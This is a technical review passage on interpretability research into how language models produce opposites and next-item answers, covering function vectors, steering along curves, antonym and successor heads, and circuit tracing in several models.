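1. They ran the model on correct prompts, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", and averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
2. They shuffled the answers, as in "hot → down, up → cold, dark →", so that the examples no longer showed the relation.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
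4. They averaged this increase over many prompts and tasks and ranked the heads by it.
5. They added up the average outputs of the top ten heads for one task. This sum is the task's function vector.

Replacing the output of GPT-J's best head raised the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points on average. The top ten heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and they attend most strongly to the answers in the example pairs. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The same heads are used for every task, but their average outputs differ by task.

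A function vector is the same for every test word, so it cannot contain the answer to each one. If it makes the model answer *hot* with *cold* and *tall* with *short*, the later layers must compute each answer from the word in the prompt.

### Results for opposites

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors only on words that the model got right when given ten examples. When they added the antonym vector at layer 9, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of these words in zero-shot prompts. Across six tasks, including capitals, plurals and French translations, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% without a vector to 57.5% with one. In the largest Llama 2 model, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

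The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues put test words into five sentence openings, such as "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", and added the vector at the last token and at every token the model then generated. The right antonym appeared within five tokens in 46% to 68% of cases, compared with less than 3% without the vector. One opening called for a synonym, but with the vector GPT-J still gave the antonym 53% of the time. For example, it gave *correct* as a synonym for *erroneous*.

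The vector seems to do more than make certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's output matrix to the antonym vector, the top five words were *lesser*, *counterpart*, *wrong*, *negate* and *destroy*. These words suggest reversal, but most antonym questions have other answers. A new vector built to give the same probabilities to the top 100 words produced the right antonym only 4.8% of the time. Another, built to match the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens, scored 39.6%.

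The 4.8% result shows that the top words are not enough. The 39.6% result is harder to interpret because the probabilities depend on only 4,096 coordinates, so matching them exactly for every token would normally recover the original vector except for its length and average value. The remaining gap of about nine points may therefore come from a difference in length or small errors in the match.

Better evidence comes from the words that the vector makes more likely in each prompt. For *static*, the log probabilities of words such as *evolving*, *flexible* and *dynamic* rose the most, by about 4, making these words roughly 50 times as likely. The log probability of *counterpart* rose by only 0.4, and that of *lesser* fell slightly. The vector's effect therefore depends on the word in the prompt.

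Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted like word vectors. Todd and colleagues used lists of words and built vectors for copying the first word, copying the last word and giving the opposite of the first word. They then computed

(opposite of first) + (copy last) − (copy first)

to get a vector for the opposite of the last word. In the largest Llama 2 model, this vector was right 47% of the time, slightly more than the 43% for a vector built directly from examples of the combined task. In GPT-J, the scores were only 7% and 2%. In the larger model, then, the difference between the vectors for "opposite" and "copy" is partly reusable, even though the difference between a word and its opposite reverses with the direction.

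### Are the later layers nonlinear?

Todd and colleagues also built vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from lists that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. They give some example answers from GPT-J:

| Word in the prompt | No vector | "Next" vector | "Previous" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sunday* | *Sunday* | *Monday* | *Saturday* |
| *Monday* | *Tuesday* | *Tuesday* | *Sunday* |
| *December* | *December* | *January* | *November* |
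| *January* | *January* | *February* | *December* |
| *z* | *z* | *a* | *y* |

They conclude from the antonym and cyclic results that a function vector does not act as an offset between word vectors, and that it triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. The first conclusion follows from the proof that no offset can carry out a cycle. The second does not follow from these results alone, because a matrix can swap opposites or map each day of the week to the next, so the layers after the insertion could in principle be entirely linear.

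A fixed matrix cannot explain why the same layers behave differently without the vector. Without it, GPT-J often repeats the word in the prompt. If it repeats both *hot* and *cold*, and adding the same vector makes it give the opposite of each, the copy-versus-opposite proof shows that the layers after the insertion cannot be affine.

The same reasoning works for the days of the week. In an affine network, the score for day *j* when the prompt contains day *i* is S(*i*, *j*) + *n*(*j*), where only the second part depends on the added vector. If the "next" vector works for all seven days, tomorrow must outscore yesterday for every *i*:

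S(*i*, *i* + 1) + *n*(*i* + 1) > S(*i*, *i* − 1) + *n*(*i* − 1)

Across the week, each day is "tomorrow" once and "yesterday" once. Adding the seven inequalities therefore cancels all the *n* terms, so the sum of S(*i*, *i* + 1) must be larger than the sum of S(*i*, *i* − 1). If the "previous" vector also works for all seven days, the second sum must be larger than the first. These two requirements contradict each other, so no affine network can do both tasks when the only change between them is which vector is added.

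This makes the cyclic argument strong, but the results leave a small gap. The examples cover only two of the seven days, and an affine network could also get those two right. The antonym score combines all the test words, so it doesn't show how often GPT-J reversed both words of a pair that it would otherwise have copied. That count would close the gap.

The experiment shows that the function vector is enough to trigger the task, but not which heads and layers then carry it out. The vector could change which tokens a later head attends to, or activate different units in a feed-forward layer, so even a complete result would not identify the nonlinear step.

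### Why late insertion fails

Todd and colleagues give another argument for nonlinearity. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect falls sharply to almost zero about two-thirds of the way through the network. They argue that if the vector were an ordinary offset, the residual stream would carry it to the output equally well from any layer.

The drop shows that the vector depends on later layers, but those layers could be linear. For example, one layer might contain a matrix that turns the task vector into a vector that raises the score of *cold*. Inserting the task vector would then work before that layer but do nothing after it. If hidden states are longer in late layers, the vector might also be too short to matter there, because normalisation divides both by the same amount. The ten heads mostly write to early and middle layers, so late layers may represent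 the same task in different directions.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, provide evidence for the last explanation. They trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them from the model, and these vectors worked at any layer, including the late layers where extracted vectors fail. The layers after the insertion point mostly rotated vectors inserted early, towards directions that raise the scores of the relevant answers, and mostly scaled vectors inserted late.

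For some tasks, a vector inserted at a late layer can succeed just by making a few possible answers more likely. But the copy-versus-opposite proof shows that even a trained vector cannot switch the model between copying a word and giving its opposite if it is inserted after the last nonlinear step other than the final normalisation. Training vectors for this task at each layer would show where the switch stops working.

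### Relations that late vectors can carry out

Some relations work as additions in later layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They applied the output matrix after each layer to see which word the model would give if it stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland after one example, the top word was *Poland* for several layers and changed to *Warsaw* at layer 19. The feed-forward part of that layer caused the change by adding its output to the residual stream.

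Merullo and colleagues saved this output and inserted it into meaningless prompts, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with *China*, and nothing in the prompt suggests capital cities. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model gave *Beijing*. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb into the past tense, each taken from a single example.

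The saved vector made the right answer the top token for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of capitalised words and 7.8% of past-tense verbs. Even when the right answer was not first, it was often close. For capitals, its average rank rose from about tenth to third. When the vector failed, it most often had no real effect, but sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as *Vienna* for Armenia. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for the other two relations.

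Subtracting the capitalisation vector made the model use lower case, as expected if the vector is an offset. Adding the same offset cannot change both *brown* to *Brown* and *Brown* to *brown*.

The word from the prompt rose to the top and then gave way to the answer only in relations where each word has one answer and each answer belongs to one word. This pattern was absent for the nationality of a person, the language of a country and the category of an animal. It appeared when the model turned adjectives such as *able* into *unable*, a type of opposite. But the examples went only from the adjective to its negated form, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether inserting a saved vector could produce the change.

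They also found that copying and changing a word depend on different parts of a model. They removed 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and asked it about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 73% when the example showed that the answer should begin with a capital letter, but by only 17% when the model could copy the colour word from the prompt.

Todd's and Merullo's findings are compatible, because their vectors could come from different stages of the same process. A function vector inserted at layer 9 could lead a later feed-forward layer to add the step from a country to its capital. A vector saved from that later layer already contains this step, so it can work without the function vector. For opposites, the step added for *hot* must differ from the one added for *cold*, so no single saved output can work for both words.

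### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested directly whether a task vector can handle a relation and its reverse. They combined tasks such as "change to upper case" with their inverses, so that the examples read "a → A, B → b, c → C". The model had to look at each letter's case before it could choose the direction. They then compared a task vector with an ordinary prompt containing ten examples in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

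| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse | Vector, both directions mixed | Examples, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| *go* and *going* | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

Letter case gives the clearest result because the model made no mistakes when given examples, and a vector worked well when the task went in only one direction. On the mixed task, the vector produced the right letter but did little better than chance on its case. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that the model capitalises by adding a vector and can undo this by subtracting the same vector. With mixed examples, the addition and subtraction may largely cancel out. The French result is weaker evidence because the model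 also struggled when given ten examples.

Dong and colleagues explain these failures with their conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, but their proofs cover only transformers with linear attention, not Llama. The experiments tested only vectors taken from the hidden state at the last arrow, and a vector obtained another way might do better.

Antonyms are the important exception. If the test words were evenly divided between the two ends of their scales, a vector that worked in only one direction could score at most 50%, so the 73% score suggests that the vector often worked in both directions. Dong and colleagues attribute this to opposites having exactly opposite vectors, but under their conjecture a single task vector could then handle only one scale of opposites.

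A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is a single task that appears often in ordinary text, so the model already has an operation that works in both directions, and a vector can trigger it. But translation from English to French and from French to English rarely appears in the same list, so the model may have no single operation for the vector to trigger.

Dong and colleagues also inserted several vectors at once, one at each arrow in the prompt. This helped only slightly on two-way tasks. In a 13-billion-parameter model with one example in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a single vector to 61.8% with several, compared with 44.8% for the example alone.

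### How reliable inserted vectors are

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a vector from one wording of a prompt works with another. The study covered 12 tasks and six models, with eight wordings per task. Each vector was the average hidden state for prompts with examples minus the average for prompts without them. For antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 73.8% with the same wording and 74.4% with a different one, so the vector does not depend on a particular wording.

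These scores are not directly comparable with those of Todd and colleagues. Every prompt named the task, as in "The opposite of *x* is", so the vector did not have to supply it. Nadaf also reported the accuracy at the layer and vector strength that worked best. The results therefore show that a vector can help a model perform a task named in the prompt, but they are weaker evidence that the vector contains the task.

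Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors and found mostly unrelated words, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. This supports the view that the vectors do not simply raise the scores of the answers. Nadaf also argues that vectors can work without the answer becoming visible in any layer. For capitals in the same Llama model, the vector reached 88% accuracy, but the right answer was among the top ten tokens in at most 7.8% of cases. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the test of the layers covered only the first.

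In the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B, adding the antonym vector did make the right antonym visible in the hidden state. This kind of insertion may therefore work differently in different models.

Researchers have also added vectors to change broader behaviour, such as a model's tone or honesty, with mixed success. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests several reasons. Adding a vector may push the hidden state outside the range the later layers were trained on, or the strength needed may vary between prompts. One fixed addition may also be too simple for the intended change, just as it is too simple to turn words into their opposites without a later nonlinear step.

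Task vectors do not always form cleanly either. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as predicting numbers with linear regression. The models learned to use examples in the prompt even though the task vectors extracted from them were noisy, so the researchers added a training method that encourages such vectors to form.

### Moving along a curve

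Researchers can also move a hidden state along a curve instead of adding the same vector to every state. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and with questions about months, letters and people's ages. For each type of question, they averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for days and months were closed loops, while those for letters and ages were open.

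For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's hidden state with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. On a circle, a straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside, where the model's hidden states normally never lie. This helps explain why the model's answers jumped between distant days on the straight path but not on the curved one. The straight path also sometimes shifted probability to unrelated words.

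Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the resulting probabilities were from those the model gives without intervention. For days, the total distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. Across the four tasks, it was about 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve. They also searched for hidden states that would make the probabilities change smoothly from one answer to the next. For days, the path through these states followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did.

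*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern for a model's predictions about numbers. Moving the hidden state in a straight line gave predictions that did not match the intended distribution, while moving it along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

Fitting such a curve requires labelled examples and some knowledge of its shape, such as whether it closes into a loop. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid both requirements by training a network to measure how much each change in the hidden state affects the output probabilities. They then find paths along which these probabilities change gradually. Their method reliably reached the intended answer on four tasks, and its paths were more natural than those of other methods when there were few possible answers.

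These results concern the path between two answers rather than the relation itself. The straight line from *Tuesday* to *Friday* still ends at *Friday*, so an offset works for that pair, though the same offset does not work for every day of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues made their changes in a late layer, after the model had largely computed the answer. The experiments show that the shape of the curve affects the model's output, but they do not show that the model counts forward by moving along it.

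## Attention heads and circuits that produce opposites

Once a prompt or a function vector has set the task, certain attention heads and feed-forward layers produce the opposite. Researchers identify them by calculating what a head's weights would do to each word, or by tracing the computation behind a single answer.

### Antonym heads

Because a head's OV matrix stays the same for every prompt, researchers can calculate what the head would add for any word without running the whole model. For a word with embedding **e**, the head's direct effect on the output scores is

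scores = U W f(**e**)

where f is the processing in the model's first layer, W is the head's OV matrix and U is the output matrix. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used this calculation to find heads that turn *Monday* into *Tuesday*. Another researcher then used it to look for antonym heads, which turn a word into its opposite.

The test used 54 pairs of opposites, such as *hot*/*cold* and *true*/*false*, in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. A head was correct for a word if it gave that word's opposite the highest score among all 108 words. These included the input word, so a head that only copied its input would always fail. The researcher judged by visual inspection that 11 of the 13 models contained antonym heads. The best head in Pythia-1b was correct for just over 60% of the words, compared with less than 1% by chance.

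This score shows that a single head can give the opposite of either word in some pairs. The list includes both words of every pair, so a head that worked in only one direction could score at most 50%. A score above 60% means the head was right on at least 65 of the 108 words, so it must have been right about both words in at least 11 of the 54 pairs. Some of its mistakes were reasonable. For example, it mapped *loud* to *soft*, but the list paired *loud* with *quiet* and *soft* with *hard*.

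In the two smallest Pythia models, the best heads instead raised the scores of all words in the same category, whether synonyms or opposites. One such head in Pythia-1b maps *north* to *south*, but also to *east*, *west* and *north* itself.

The calculation assumes that a head attends to the word whose opposite is sought, which it may not do in a real prompt. The researcher therefore gave four models a list of opposites, one pair per line, such as "true false" and "hot cold", and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. In two of the models, replacing the head with the best antonym score harmed predictions of the second word in each pair more than replacing any other head. Other heads matter too, perhaps because the model must first detect that each line contains a pair of opposites.

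### Antonym heads in larger models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, made a similar calculation for 20 relations in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For antonyms, they used about 90 pairs and ranked each opposite against the model's whole vocabulary. They counted a head as an antonym head if the opposite was among its top 10 tokens for at least 15% of the pairs, or its top 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies.

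All six models had antonym heads. Elhelo and Geva also ran the models on short prompts containing the same words and checked which tokens each head's actual output favoured. The scores calculated from the weights agreed closely with these results:

| Model | Antonym heads | Score of the best head | Correlation with actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 60% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 37% | 0.86 |
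| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 62% | 0.91 |

This test is more lenient than the one with 54 pairs, because a head can pass while ranking the input word above its opposite. Opposites are often close neighbours, so a head that ranks any related word highly might also score well. But such a head should score about as well on synonyms, and the best synonym score in Llama 3.1 70B was only 27%.

The result for Llama 3.1 70B also helps show how much depends on the first layer. The words in the 54-pair test had already passed through that layer, whose nonlinear steps might have added information about the opposite. Elhelo and Geva also applied the first feed-forward layer in the other models, but they got better results without it in Llama 3.1 70B. The 62% score therefore comes from a linear calculation, which multiplies the word's embedding by the OV matrix and then by the output matrix.

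These tests do not show whether the heads apply a general rule. The words are common, and training could have stored many of the pairs in the OV matrix individually. Testing a head on rare opposites, or on invented words whose meanings the prompt explains, would help distinguish a rule from stored pairs.

### Negative eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix W is a vector **v** that W only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that W**v** = λ**v**, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A reflection has eigenvalues of −1 for the directions it reverses and 1 for those it leaves unchanged. Complex eigenvalues, which have an imaginary part, correspond to rotations.

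In almost all the models in the 54-pair study, the largest eigenvalues of the best antonym head's OV matrix were negative, had almost no imaginary part and were close to 1 in size. The matrix therefore reverses vectors along the corresponding directions and hardly changes their length, much as a reflection does. It is not a reflection, however, because a head has far fewer internal dimensions than the hidden state, so the matrix sends most directions to zero. The category head in Pythia-1b did not show this eigenvalue pattern.

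An antonym head has to preserve the scale as well as reverse the pole. In the earlier two-coordinate example, reversing only the pole turns *hot*, at (1, 1), into *cold*, at (−1, 1). Reversing the scale coordinate too gives (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to *cold*, so adding this vector would lower the score of *hot* without raising the score of *cold*. In five of their six models, Elhelo and Geva found heads that suppress the word they read, and such heads could also have negative eigenvalues. The researcher suggests that some of an antonym head's remaining eigenvalues preserve the scale.

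The eigenvalues are also hard to interpret because a model can represent the same word differently at its input and output, so an eigenvalue of 1 could produce opposites and an eigenvalue of −1 could copy. The researcher tried to isolate the reversed directions and change them directly, but the results were inconclusive, possibly because the heads also translate between the two representations. The eigenvalues are consistent with a reflection, but they don't establish that reversing these directions turns *hot* into *cold*.

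### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested days, months, letters, numbers and words such as *first*. A head passed the test for *Monday* if it scored *Tuesday* above every other day, and counted as a successor head if it passed for more than half of all the tokens. The right answers for *Sunday* and *December* were *Monday* and *January*.

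A single head can handle such different sequences because the first layer gives their members partly shared representations. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features, one for each final digit of a token's position in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in *2*, *32*, *second* and *February*. Multiplying a feature by the head's OV matrix and the output matrix gave the highest scores to numbers ending in the next digit, with 9 leading to 0. Unlike a fixed offset, a matrix can carry out this ten-step cycle.

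They then subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for *fifth* and added the feature for 7, which made the head produce *eighth*. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is generally biased towards larger numbers. They did not work for days or letters, so the digit features cannot fully explain how the head turns *Monday* into *Tuesday*.

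The same head also helps complete acronyms. Luger, Kamath and colleagues warn in *HeadVis* (2026) that what a head does across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow test suggests. In some heads of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relation between opposites affects only the attention weights, and the OV matrix copies the attended token. If *hot* appeared earlier in a text, such a head can attend from *cold* to the token that followed *hot* and copy it.

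Models use reversals for more than producing opposites. Luger and colleagues also found a head whose matrices for computing attention scores reverse a similarity. The hidden states of countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, which these matrices change to −0.47. In sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities 98% of the time.

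### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. They first trained a set of 30 million features to replace the model's feed-forward layers. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

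The resulting graphs contain separate groups of features for the word, the operation and the language. In the original model, Lindsey and colleagues replaced each group with features from another prompt:

| Group | Location | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The token for *small*, early layers | Features for the heat of *hot* | An opposite of *hot* |
| Operation | The last token, middle layers | Features for synonyms | A synonym of *small* |
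| Language | The last token, first few layers | Features for another language | The opposite of *small* in that language |

The features for *hot* and for synonyms came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese prompts, where the model answered in the prompt's language. The model therefore represents the word and the operation in a form that the three languages share. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts.

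Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal activity to change the operation, and the answer began to change at about four times normal. This shows that the features can change the operation, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses them at normal strength. The antonym and synonym features point in directions that are far from opposite, so the model does not represent "synonym" as the reverse of "antonym".

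The graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues include the differences between the two models as error terms, which have no interpretation. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. The swaps changed the original model's answers, which is independent evidence for the main groups of features.

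The replacement model also omits the most important step, computing where heads attend. It reuses the attention weights from the original model's run as fixed values. The graphs show that features for *small* lead to features for *large*, but not why the model applies this change instead of copying *small*. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the antonym features act by changing where heads attend, an effect their method could not trace.

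### How the prompt selects the heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that includes attention. Let **s** be the vector for a "small" feature at the word *petit* and **l** the vector for a "large" feature at the last token. The contribution of one head to the connection between them is proportional to

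α **l** · (W**s**)

where W is the head's OV matrix and α is its attention weight from the last token to *petit*. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carried the connection from "small" to "large", as they would if these were antonym heads.

Kamath and colleagues then examined why the heads attended to *petit*. Before the softmax, an attention score is a sum of terms, each the product of a feature at one token and a feature at the other. Features for "opposite" at the last token and features for adjectives at *petit* both contributed to the scores. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the last token's side of this calculation, the model answered *petit* or a synonym such as *faible* instead of *grand*. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

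The prompt changes α, which can determine how strongly the model applies the linear map from "small" to "large". This is the kind of nonlinear step that the copy-versus-opposite proof requires. Without that map, other parts of the network can still bring information about *petit* to the last token, which would explain why the model then repeats the word or gives a synonym.

If a function vector for "opposite" works by directing attention to the word, it must be present before these heads run. That would also help explain why extracted vectors stop working in late layers.

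The evidence for this explanation comes from two different models. The weights of Pythia-1b show that one head reverses pairs in both directions, while the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the prompt controls heads that lead from "small" to "large". Kamath and colleagues did not test whether the same heads lead from "large" to "small". A stronger test would be to find a head that reverses both words in a pair, change only its attention weights, and check whether the model switches between copying and giving opposites for both words.

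### What the feed-forward layers contribute

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produces opposites through its own feed-forward units, without training replacements for them. They asked the model for the opposites of *big*, *small*, *fast*, *slow*, *hot* and *cold* in nine languages. For each unit, they measured how well its contribution to the answer distinguished one language, word or scale from the others.

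Hundreds of units were specific to a language, and tens were specific to a word or a scale. One unit in layer 14, for example, corresponds to temperature, the scale that *hot* and *cold* share. The word-specific units were in the early and middle layers, and the scale-specific units were only in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the model identifies a word's scale before or while finding its opposite.

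Arora and colleagues found no single unit for "opposite" that was active across all the prompts, although they had found one for capitals when they asked about American states. The model could still represent the task by spreading it over many units. Their method could also have missed a unit, because it holds the attention weights fixed when it scores units. A unit that affects the answer only by changing where heads attend would score zero.

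Feed-forward layers seem to contribute more in negation, which often leaves many possible answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers builds a representation of "not Europe" and slightly lowers the scores of words such as *Europeans*. The attention effect peaks at layer 14, and feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 then favour concepts that fit "not Europe". By contrast, *small* has only a few common opposites, so an antonym head can already favour specific answers, and later layers may only need to select between words such as *large* and *big* and put the answer in the right language.
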